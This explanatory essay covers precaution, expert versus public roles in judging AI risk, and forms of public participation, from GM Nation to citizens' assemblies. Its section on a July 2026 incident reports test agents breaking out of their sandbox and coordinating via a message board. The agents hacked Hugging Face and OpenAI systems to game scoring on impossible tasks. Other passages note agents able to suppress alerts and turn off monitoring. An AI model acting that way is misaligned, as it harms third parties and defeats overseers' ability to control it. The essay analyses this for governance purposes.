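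Such a judgment can shift the burden of proof. If critics have to prove that the model in the example is dangerous, 1,000 clean tests will probably settle the argument in the company's favor. But those tests are far too few if the company has to prove that the model fails less than once in a million attempts. After the July incident, a group of American states tried to shift the burden onto the company. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the incident, and made resuming depend on what the company could show.

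Ignorance also makes reversible decisions more valuable. Stirling wants advisers to ask how easily people could undo a technology's effects and change course if it turned out badly. Within hours, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Two models with identical test results may therefore deserve different decisions. Wynne adds that society should keep several ways of meeting the same need, so that it has an alternative if one proves harmful.

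Monitoring also matters more, and it has to cover places where nobody expects trouble. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the July tests. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but a monitor built by people who already know how one failure happened may be better at catching that failure than the next one.

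Finally, people can set limits before they have a reason to explain away a bad result. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Nobody has to prove that the activity is dangerous. An assessor could ask a company to set similar limits on a release, such as the number of confirmed injuries at which it will withdraw the model.

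Experts often worry that the public will panic if they admit ignorance. Wynne replies that research on ordinary people contradicts this, because they deal with unexpected hazards every day. But he does not discuss threats to everyone's life, which are not everyday hazards.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

All of these changes are forms of precaution, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since the early 2000s that precaution, taken seriously, forbids everything. Suppose a model might speed up cancer research and might also help someone make a weapon. If a company must avoid any choice that could cause serious harm, it cannot release the model, but it cannot withhold it either, because patients could die waiting for a treatment.

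The objection works well against strict versions of precaution. *The Idea of Precaution* examines a duty to prevent possible damage, or keep it within permissible limits, even if people know only that its probability is greater than zero. Nearly every option has some probability of causing damage. The objection also applies to Wynne, who wants precaution wherever harm is possible.

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, which deals with dangerous biological research, suggests that precaution can be a way of deliberating rather than a rule that dictates a decision. People examine their starting assumptions, including who carries the burden of proof. Similarly, *Framing ‘fracking’* reports that Stirling calls precaution "a general discipline in technological choice" and wants more attention to alternatives. On this view, the company has more than two options. For instance, it could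 give the model to a few cancer hospitals and count any deaths from the delay among the harms of keeping it from everyone else.

This answers the charge of paralysis, but someone still has to decide, weighing the patients against the possible victims of a weapon. Reversibility doesn't settle the matter, because a patient's death during a six-month delay is as irreversible as a death caused by the weapon. The decision requires rough estimates of how many people each option might save or kill, which is one reason Jasanoff's questions cannot replace prediction. Wynne also cites research suggesting that precautionary rules change the direction of innovation without hindering it. The studies he lists are about environmental regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, so they offer little guidance on what would be lost by delaying AI.

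### When the first failure could be the last

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. If a model permanently escaped human control, or helped someone start a pandemic that killed most people, an excellent inquiry afterwards would do very little good. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July incident, calls it a major warning shot and writes that it "might be the last one we get".

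People can often learn from smaller failures instead. Engineers improved reactors by studying worn pumps and minor leaks as well as accidents. This helps only if small failures have the same causes as large ones and somebody acts on them in time. The July 2026 attack is a discouraging example. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

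The objection is therefore sound for any step whose first failure could be irreversible. It is a reason to divide a large step into smaller ones whose failures people could recover from, such as giving an agent access to one isolated computer before a whole network. If no smaller step would reveal the danger, people cannot count on learning as they go. They have to rely on fallible predictions and decide whether anyone has the right to take the risk.

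### Why a failure does not explain itself

Jasanoff thinks people often disagree about what lesson to draw from a failure, whereas many theorists assume that there is a correct lesson and that the difficulty is getting people to accept it. She compares policymakers with historians, who agree that a regime fell but not on why. She wants people to weigh the rival explanations without insisting on a single cause.

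She used Bhopal as an example of an industry keeping only the lessons that fit its assumptions. Wynne gives a more vivid example, the ozone hole. NASA's satellites had measured it, he writes, but the agency's staff had programmed the computers to treat such large changes as false data, and NASA at first denied the British findings. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change warned its own authors in 2005 guidance, which Wynne quotes, that groups tend to converge on a view, become overconfident in it and stay too close to their earlier estimates.

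Jasanoff's position also carries a danger. If every failure has several explanations, whoever caused it can always choose a flattering one. But she asks people to assess the explanations, which implies that some will be worse than others.

### Three readings of the Hugging Face incident

Nobody disputes the outline of what happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, without the safeguards it applies to public products. Agents got out of their test environment, cooperated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face. They later broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from a research model the company had never planned to release. The disclosed damage was limited, according to Scientific American. OpenAI says the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and that its own customers'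 data was unaffected.

**METR.** Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They explain that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible, which their testers didn't know, and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for some hours, more than 90 percent joined quickly, although they recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators advise companies to bring in outside researchers early and give them full records. Their own experience supports this advice, because they substantially expanded and revised their report each time OpenAI gave them more data.

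OpenAI set many of the terms of this investigation. It chose the dates, and it agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, or how much damage was done. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the investigators say the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits, partly because it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators also admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They deserve credit for disclosing all this, but their report is not a full inquiry.

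OpenAI's explanation of the incident changed over the summer. Lewis Silkin's *Houdini meet AI agents* (2026), a law firm's commentary from July, quotes OpenAI's first "primary lesson", that security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities, which treats the advance as a given. By August 26 OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" and had found more fault with itself. Its training had reinforced some forms of cheating. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks it set, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. It had left its best safeguards switched off, and the managers who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

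OpenAI concluded that it needs stronger isolation, more monitoring, clearer authority to stop a test, and training that rewards agents for giving up on a broken task. It also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. This is more than Jasanoff's account would predict, because the delay was costly and the company criticized its own organization. But OpenAI still assumes that it should keep building such models and decide for itself when they are safe enough to continue.

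California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects that assumption. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He described it as one of 80 known incidents and refused to let the company blame machines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit calls the company's conduct a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. He concludes that companies need a legal reason to be careful. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) adds that the public should not have to pay for its own protection against such experiments.

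Bonta also points to OpenAI's report in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. This weakens the case for relying on monitoring as the main remedy. But a lawsuit is an argument for one side, and no court has ruled on this one yet. OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The three readings differ over what kind of not knowing was involved. California says the attack was foreseeable, so on its account OpenAI faced at most uncertainty. OpenAI says people did not yet understand what the message board implied, which sounds more like ignorance. The warning in May counts against that defense, at least for the final weeks, because part of the organization had seen the behavior, but the people who needed to know had not. In her 2003 essay, Jasanoff complains that policymakers lack ways "to use what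 is already known", and more research would not have solved that problem.

Evidence could help decide between the explanations. If impossible tasks were the main cause, agents should behave much better once OpenAI removes those tasks or rewards agents for stopping. If the cause was OpenAI's culture, the company should keep having other kinds of failures, and more of them than its competitors. If models everywhere have become capable enough to do this, other companies should have similar incidents at about the same time. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems. That favors the last explanation, though it would also fit an industry-wide rush. California's figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret until someone counts incidents at other companies in the same way.

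All three explanations may be partly right. Comparing them properly would take an investigator who could choose the questions and dates, and would also ask Hugging Face and its users what they lost. A trial might force OpenAI to hand over records that METR never saw. But the court's job would be to decide whether the company broke California law, and if the two sides settle first, those records may never become public.

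## Dividing the work between experts and citizens

If California's case against OpenAI reaches trial, computer scientists will probably testify about how the agents escaped, but a judge will decide whether the company's conduct was a public nuisance. AI risk assessments seldom divide the work this way. The specialists who measure what a model can do often also decide how much risk is acceptable, though only the measuring clearly requires their training. Scholars of science and technology have debated for more than twenty years where specialists' work should end.

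### Collins and Evans on who counts as an expert

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) starts from a dilemma. A government may be paralyzed if it puts technical decisions to the widest possible democratic process, but it may provoke popular opposition if it leaves them to experts. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars mostly took scientists' authority for granted. From the early 1970s they studied how scientists reach agreement, found ordinary judgment and politics in the process, and argued for letting more people take part in technical decisions. The sociologists Collins and Evans belonged to that movement and stood by its findings, but complained that it had never explained where participation should stop, which they call the "problem of extension".

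They would limit it to people with relevant experience. Perhaps a dozen scientists work directly on the question in a narrow scientific dispute. Long practice in the specialty separates them from their colleagues, not an extra degree. Someone with the right experience can therefore belong to the group without a degree, while a distinguished scientist from another field does not. By this standard, a famous physicist has no special authority on whether a chatbot could help someone make a virus, but a self-taught hacker who has spent years getting past chatbots' safeguards might have some.

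Collins and Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", knowing enough to add to a field, from "interactional expertise", knowing enough to hold a useful conversation with people who can. When two groups of experts need each other's knowledge, at least one has to understand the other's language, or somebody has to translate. For example, scientists studying AIDS treatments listened to activists in San Francisco only after the activists had learned the language of the research.

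Sometimes this theory calls for less public involvement. In July 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as proof that the method was safe. Other experts pointed out that the testers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and left no track beyond the point of impact. Wheels or track could have made the damage worse. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner full of dummies to test a fuel designed to prevent fires. Viewers saw the plane burn and concluded that the fuel had failed. Specialists noticed that the crash was more severe than planned, that some passengers could have escaped, and that much of the fuel had not burned.

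Television audiences could not have known these things, so Collins and Evans have a good case for leaving the interpretation to specialists. They would include specialists working for environmental and safety groups, which matters because the board had an interest in the result of its own test. An AI company could mislead people in the same way with a video of its model refusing a terrorist's request.

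### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

Both sides of the debate rely on Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, northwest England. In early May 1986, heavy rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on Britain's hills. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on May 13 officials found 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000, and that on June 20 they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks.

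Three weeks looked like plenty of time. A lamb gets rid of half its caesium about every 12 days, so after 21 days a lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would be down to

1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 450

This works only if the lamb stops eating caesium. Scientists expected the soil to hold the caesium, because research had found that lowland clay did. But the hills have acidic, peaty soil, and the Food Standards Agency explains that caesium passes easily from such soil into grass. In July the government made the ban indefinite. The restrictions initially covered more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom, and the last of them ended in June 2012.

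Officials had told farmers to keep their lambs until the radioactivity fell. The farmers knew that a hill farm has too little good grass for this, and that lambs lose value if kept too long. They choose when to sell by weighing prices, pasture, disease, the condition of the breeding ewes and their own need for cash. They were also suspicious of scientists' confident statements, because little is certain in farming. Nisbet does not credit the farmers with spotting the mistake about the soil, which a specialist in upland soils might have caught.

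The farmers' knowledge was most useful for judging remedies. In 1997, scientists and farmers discussed alternatives to the controls, including clean feed and doses of Prussian Blue, a pigment that reduces how much caesium a sheep's gut absorbs. Farmers or other groups rejected many of these, for reasons including cost, damage to sensitive land and the image of hill lamb as a natural product. But the restrictions ended only after specialists had estimated how much radiation people would get from eating the lamb. Those who ate the most would get no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. Farmers had helped with the monitoring for years and discussed the findings at a workshop, but they could not have made that estimate themselves.

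Collins and Evans therefore see two groups of experts, one of which has no certificates. They ask readers to imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had a right to be heard because they owned the sheep, but the farmers would still have had the knowledge. The example usefully separates having a stake in a decision from knowing something that would improve it.

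Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and restated his view in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). He accepts that scientists know more about technical questions within their training, but he thinks the dispute is about who decides what the question is. When officials call something a "risk issue", they assume that people care only about the risk and that anyone who disagrees must have misunderstood the science.

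Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant, but nobody had earlier measurements from the hills that could settle the matter. One farmer told Wynne that blaming the plant would have threatened relationships with a brother and neighbors who worked there, though farming friends from further away did blame it. This difficulty had little to do with understanding radiation. Wynne's original study, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, concludes that people's trust in scientific advice depends on the relationships and identities they feel it affects.

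Jasanoff replied in 2003 with *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. In *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), she writes that more knowledge and more participation often produce confusion, and that good decisions also need trust and community. In *No funeral bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) reject a clean division between technical and political questions, because deciding which facts matter already involves a value judgment.

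Collins and Evans are more convincing about who can answer a technical question, but Wynne and Jasanoff are more convincing about who should choose the question. Collins and Evans would leave that choice to politics, but as Wynne points out, officials often present the question and the answer together as "science", so the public never gets to debate the choice. However, Wynne gives decision-makers little help with the problem of extension, such as whether an agency that has heard from the farmers should also consult the butchers.

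The farmers' case is a good guide to AI where people have similar experience. The farmers had worked with the same animals on the same hills for years and could see the results of their decisions. Similarly, a nurse who has used a diagnostic system every day for a year may know when colleagues ignore its warnings and which safeguards would fail on a busy night. Nobody has that kind of experience with an unreleased model or a catastrophe that has never happened, so the case gives no reason to think that the public can tell whether a model can design a virus.

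### Whether this scholarship feeds distrust of science

Critics have accused science studies of undermining science since the "science wars" of the 1990s. If scholars teach that facts are partly political, a company can dismiss any inconvenient finding as politics. Edward Sudall, a graduate of the field, makes the charge forcefully in *Constructive Critique* (2022) and adds that the position defeats itself, because if experts deserve no special hearing, neither do experts on expertise. Collins concedes in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that postmodernism, a much larger movement with "an antiscience flavor", swamped his group's early work.

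Jasanoff and Simmet answer that Americans were fighting over official facts long before this. After the New Deal, businesses worried about the government's growing expertise and pressed for a law, passed in 1946, that made it easier to challenge agencies in court. Groups of every political persuasion then used the law to dispute the government's facts. From the late 1970s, industries accused regulators of "bad science". According to Jasanoff and Simmet, these were disputes about what government should do, and both sides made them worse by arguing as if only the facts were at issue. They think citizens accept public facts when the process behind them is fair, transparent, and open to criticism and appeal.

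This history shows that lobbyists did not need sociologists to teach them how to attack science, but the scholarship may still have done harm, and neither side measures its influence. Sudall's charge of self-contradiction works against anyone who thinks all opinions are equally good, but Jasanoff and Simmet don't think that. They criticize the first Trump administration for failing to show "simple respect for expert opinion", mainly citing its treatment of climate science. But they also write that reality "should be up for debate", provided the debate is about whose reality counts and by what measures. An AI company that disliked an evaluator's findings could easily quote that phrase without the condition.

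### Jasanoff's seven questions

Jasanoff has a test that people can apply to the company's doubts as well as to the evaluator's findings. In an August 2026 interview with Harvard Magazine, Farrar (2026), in *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, records seven questions for finding the right balance between an experts-only process and an open referendum. They closely follow a list in *No funeral bells*. In slightly different words, they are:

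1. Who set the questions for the experts?
2. Who claims to have expert knowledge?
3. What authority do they have?
4. What evidence do they use?
5. Who oversees or criticizes their work?
6. How can people with opposing views express them?
7. How do people settle disagreements?

Jasanoff says in the same interview that we may be satisfied if a close-knit group of scientists convinces its own members about something as esoteric as a new subatomic particle, but that people may want more public involvement and transparency when it comes to infectious diseases. This brings her closer to Collins and Evans than their 2003 exchange might suggest.

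Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and how much risk of this would be acceptable. The seven questions have quite different answers for the two tasks:

| Question | Measuring the ability | Deciding how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | Usually the company | Often nobody outside the company |
| Who claims expertise? | Biologists and people who design tests | Nobody, for the decision itself |
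| What authority? | Training and relevant experience | Legal power, or consent from the people at risk |
| What evidence? | Experiments with and without the model | Estimates of harm and benefit, and what people say they would accept |
| Who oversees it? | Outside evaluators, if they have access | Legislatures, courts and the press |
| How can opponents object? | By proposing a harder test or publishing a dissent | Through hearings, campaigns and elections |
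| How do disagreements end? | Often with another experiment | With a decision by someone entitled to make it |

Specialists should do most of the measuring, because the evidence is technical and a better experiment can resolve many disputes, so it makes no sense to vote on whether a model passed. But a company has too much power over the result if it chooses what to test and also controls who can check the findings. Outside specialists should be able to repeat the test, and people without technical training should have a say in which abilities the company tests for.

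Nobody has special training in how much danger other people ought to accept. A biologist can estimate how many people a virus might kill, and an economist can estimate what a delay would cost, but neither estimate shows whether the risk is worth taking. That decision needs to involve more than experts, although a legislature could make it without a referendum.

The seven questions have no scoring rule, so two people could agree on every answer and still disagree about how open the process should be. It may help to ask what would remain in dispute if the experts had all the evidence they wanted. Experts can handle the disputes that more evidence would settle, provided others can check their work. Non-experts have a stronger claim to take part in resolving the rest.

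### Citizens set the limits, experts work within them

Citizens could set the aims and the acceptable risk, while experts design the tests and safeguards. Citizens could also review afterwards whether companies and officials kept to the limits. Congress divided the work similarly in 1958, when it banned food additives that cause cancer and left scientists to find out which ones do. Collins and Evans also allow for this division, since they accept that experts and the public may disagree about acceptable risk.

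The two jobs are hard to separate, though. Suppose citizens decide that a company must not release a model that doubles a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory step. Experts give 50 beginners the model and another 50 only a search engine. Ten people in the first group succeed and five in the second. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six, so by the usual statistical standard the experts have not found an effect.

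But if the model really did raise the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, a trial of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. The experts would need about 200 people in each group to miss it only one time in five. Someone has to decide whether to pay for the larger trial and whether to hold the model back in the meantime. Statisticians can calculate how often each kind of mistake will happen, but that calculation doesn't settle whether it is worse to delay a useful model or to release a dangerous one. If citizens leave that choice to the experts, the experts will decide how much risk is acceptable.

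The same difficulty can arise even when residents help set the standard. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports on work in Montréal with 30 community organizations on a system that generates images of public spaces. The communities supplied 634 concepts, from which the project derived six criteria for judging the images. Reducing the concepts to six criteria takes technical skill, but it also determines whose concerns the system will reflect.

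The division is still worth making because the two jobs are distinct, even though they overlap. Experts could list the choices that depend on which mistake is worse and take the important ones back to the citizens. They should also report when a limit is impractical to check, which might be true of a failure rate below one in a million. Citizens could then relax the limit, wait, or decide not to allow the model. This process is slower than giving experts a limit and leaving the rest to them.

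### Technical difficulty

Most people can't tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one, so they could be misled as badly as the audiences of the 1984 crash tests were.

Citizens who set a limit need someone to explain what the test results mean, but they do not have to design the tests, just as jurors do not have to perform autopsies. The subject's difficulty is also a reason to be careful about which experts to trust. Collins and Evans observe that scientists outside a specialty learn about it from simplified accounts and often feel more certain about it than the scientists who work in it. A computer science professor who has never tested a frontier model may be in this position.

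The reply works for questions about aims and acceptable risk, but not for measurement, where the objection is correct. Even when citizens set the limits, they depend on whoever explains the evidence to them. In the flask test, that was the chairman of the electricity board, and the board was testing its own method. Citizens would need to hear from specialists who disagree with one another, including some the company does not pay.

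### Secrecy of hazardous information

A detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon might itself help someone make one, and it is more likely to leak if more people see it.

Citizens rarely need such details to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They can read in a summary that 10 of 50 beginners completed a dangerous step, without learning which step it was. A few vetted outsiders could read the full results and check that the summary is fair.

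That deals with most of the hazard, but it does less to establish trust. In the interview with Farrar, Jasanoff points out that intellectual property rights already close off many areas of knowledge to the public. A company could call a result too dangerous to publish when it is only embarrassing, and citizens would have no way to tell. Vetted outsiders reduce this problem, because people then have to trust an independent evaluator instead of the company. They would help little if the government chose evaluators close to the industry.

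### Speed

An AI agent can break into a computer network in hours, but a group of citizens might need months to agree. Sudall similarly argues that during COVID-19, public deliberation on masks and lockdowns would have been unnecessary or even harmful when every hour mattered.

Before an emergency, citizens could decide what officials may do without asking and what they may never do. Officials would then act quickly within those limits, and citizens would review their conduct afterward. Experts are not always quick either, and Sudall also complains that health agencies gave noncommittal advice about masks early in the pandemic.

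The reply is convincing for emergencies that people can foresee. It is weaker for unforeseen ones, because limits written for one kind of incident may not suit another. Companies also improve their models so fast that a limit could be out of date within a year. But officials can exaggerate the lack of time. In 1986, officials waited more than five weeks after finding contaminated lamb to impose the first ban. In that time, they could have telephoned some hill farmers and asked how long a farm could keep its lambs.

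### Public misjudgment of rare catastrophes

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember or imagine it. They may therefore worry too much about a disaster they have seen in films, and too little about one that has never happened. Collins and Evans list other cases in which they think campaigners or the public were wrong. In the 1970s, for instance, citizens' groups campaigned for Laetrile, a useless cancer treatment. British parents avoided the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the years around 2000 because of a supposed link with autism.

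Experts misjudge danger too. The vaccine scare began with a doctor's paper in a leading medical journal, and government scientists expected the caesium problem to last three weeks. Experts also have no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check their estimates. Someone who refuses a risk an expert would accept may understand the facts correctly but have different values.

This reply only partly succeeds. Experts' mistakes do not show that the public would make fewer, so they are no reason to decide probabilities by vote. Majorities can also be wrong about values. Sudall notes that the British Parliament legalized homosexuality when most people opposed it. A majority might accept an AI risk that would fall mainly on a minority, so any limits citizens set should protect the people most exposed.

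Citizens also can't sensibly accept or refuse a risk if they have no idea how large it is. Experts could help by expressing the same estimate in several ways. A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year may sound negligible, but over an 80-year lifetime it adds up to about 1 in 125 if the yearly risk stays the same.

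## Choosing a form of public participation

Citizens can help decide how much AI risk is acceptable only if somebody gives them a way to do it. One person might question experts for four days, while another answers a chatbot for five minutes on a bus. These are the main forms, with typical sizes and times:

| Form | Who takes part | Time per person | What they can decide | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
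| Consensus conference | A panel of perhaps 10 to 20 lay people | Several days | What to ask experts, and what to recommend | The body that called it, and the press |
| Citizens' assembly | A few dozen to about 150 people chosen by lot | Four days to several months of weekends | What to recommend, and sometimes which issues to discuss | Usually a government or parliament |
| Large online deliberation | Hundreds or thousands of people in small groups | Hours to a few days | Whether they support proposals, which the organizer has usually written | The company or agency that pays |
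| Survey or vote on statements | About 1,000 people or more | Minutes | Which statements to support, and sometimes new ones to add | The company or agency that pays |
| Consultation by chatbot | Potentially millions of users | Minutes | Nothing directly, though their answers may influence a draft | The company that runs the chatbot |

With any of these forms, a duty to act on the result, or even to reply to it, comes only from the law or from what the sponsor has promised.

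Small groups have more time to think, but they can leave out small minorities. If 1 percent of the population faces an unusual harm, an assembly of 40 people drawn purely at random will include none of them about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). Organizers who want to hear from such people have to invite them separately.

### GM Nation, 2003

In 2003 the British government used several of these methods on one question, whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It called the exercise *GM Nation?* and promised to listen to the public.

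The debate's official evaluators describe its design in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005). In November 2002 the organizers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, mostly with no previous involvement in the subject, to find out what ordinary people wanted to ask. For six weeks in June and July 2003, anyone could come to a public meeting. Six large meetings attracted about 1,000 people, and councils and voluntary groups held more than 600 smaller ones. The organizers estimated total attendance at 20,000. They received 36,553 questionnaires, about half of them online. They also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population for ten small groups, which met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, members looked into the subject for themselves and kept diaries.

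The official report found general unease, little support for growing GM crops soon, and widespread mistrust of the government and multinational companies. According to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The 77 people were less certain, wanting a delay but seeing possible benefits such as cheaper medicines. After two weeks of reading and talking, they were more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks.

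Critics objected that people with strong opinions had filled the meetings. The organizers had pointed to the small groups as evidence that the wider public felt much the same, but played down this claim after a letter in *Nature* challenged it. The polling company MORI surveyed 1,363 people for the evaluators just after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither.

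A large response does not solve this problem. Suppose that 36 percent of the public opposes GM food and that opponents are three times as likely as everyone else to return a questionnaire. Their share of the replies will be

(0.36 × 3) / (0.36 × 3 + 0.64) ≈ 0.63

That is 63 percent, and it would be about the same whether 1,000 people replied or a million. With 36,553 replies, chance alone would shift the result by only about half a percentage point, compared with nearly three points for a survey of MORI's size. The survey is still a better guide to public opinion, because its respondents did not select themselves.

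But the survey also supported part of what the debate had found, since 85 percent of respondents thought that people didn't know enough about the long-term health effects of GM food. The open debate was a poor way to count opponents but a fairly good way to find out what worried people. Politicians sometimes treated it as a count anyway, as when the Conservative John Whittingdale cited it in Parliament as showing that 90 percent of the public opposed growing GM crops commercially.

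### What the debate changed

The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the government's decision on March 9, 2004. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, shows that she opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that scientists had tested in field trials, and accepted one GM maize in principle. Her main reason in each case was the effect on farmland wildlife. Whittingdale asked what the point of the public debate had been. Beckett replied that the advisers who proposed it had wanted to explore the public's concerns and questions, and had never intended a referendum.

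Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had only a minor influence and that its results had no clear input into policy. That may be slightly harsh, since Beckett said people wanted caution and strong regulation and that her rules provided both. However, a government could have said the same without ever holding the debate.

Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up its plans to grow it in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that the company blamed government constraints for making the crop uneconomic. Britain therefore had no commercial GM crops for the time being, much as most participants had wanted. The debate's influence on this outcome is hard to judge, because the constraints may have been partly due to public hostility that predated it.

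The organizers had little time and only £500,000. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, told The Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". The debate was also poorly designed. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues found that the people running it lacked relevant expertise, so more money alone might not have fixed its problems. The government also kept the debate separate from its reviews of the science and the economics, which made it harder for the public's questions to influence what the specialists studied.

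Many participants expected the debate to have no effect. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the official report on their suspicion that it was "only a camouflage and its results would be ignored".

### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have mostly asked narrower questions. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, that asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be interesting" and could add their own. One added that AI should not spread Marxist ideology. Anthropic then trained a version of its Claude model on the resulting principles. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), this version was less biased in some areas than the one trained on the company's own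 principles.

The experiment changed a real model, a more definite result than GM Nation's. But participants could influence only how the model behaved. The engineers could not have trained it on a statement such as "do not build this." Anthropic also did not make public input a regular practice. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with help from the model and a few outside experts.

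Anthropic has also tried consultation by chatbot. In one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. This exercise reached more countries than any other described here, but it included only people who already used Claude. Landemore doesn't mention any decision that it changed.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, also from 2023, funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting the public's views on how people should use AI. Since the teams were testing methods, the public had no say in whether OpenAI should build a model. Landemore, who advised the program, writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

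Meta gave people more opportunity to talk to one another. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, on a Community Forum about bullying and harassment in its virtual reality products. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the subject in small online groups. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. Participants considered how open chatbots should be with users, how to handle cultural differences and how long to keep people's data. All these questions concerned products Meta had already decided to offer. Landemore thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she names no product that Meta changed as a result.

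Most of these figures come from Landemore's essay. She wants the companies to do much more of this work, so she has some interest in presenting the pilots as proof that her plan is practical.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

People in a citizens' assembly can have much more control over the agenda. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the Swiss technical university held for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a survey, and 177, or about one in 40 of those invited, said they could attend for four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organizers partly corrected for this by adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection, then drew 40 people.

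The 40 participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an official label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI providers and users.

The assembly's participants chose the issues themselves, so they could have questioned whether companies should build more powerful models at all. They asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions alone and rejected an "all-AI" world. But none of their 20 proposals would stop a company from training a larger model, even though 63 percent of the people surveyed beforehand were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants may have felt that a Swiss assembly could do little about foreign companies.

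The organizer had some stake in the outcome. A professor from EPFL's AI center gave the introductory talk, and one proposal was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as an example. Participants also left with a more favorable view of AI on average. This doesn't mean anyone steered them. A separate association designed the process, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, a trade union or a group campaigning against AI would probably have invited some different speakers.

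The report offers the proposals as "a working basis" for further discussion. It does not name any authority that must respond to them or mention any policy change that had followed by February 2026.

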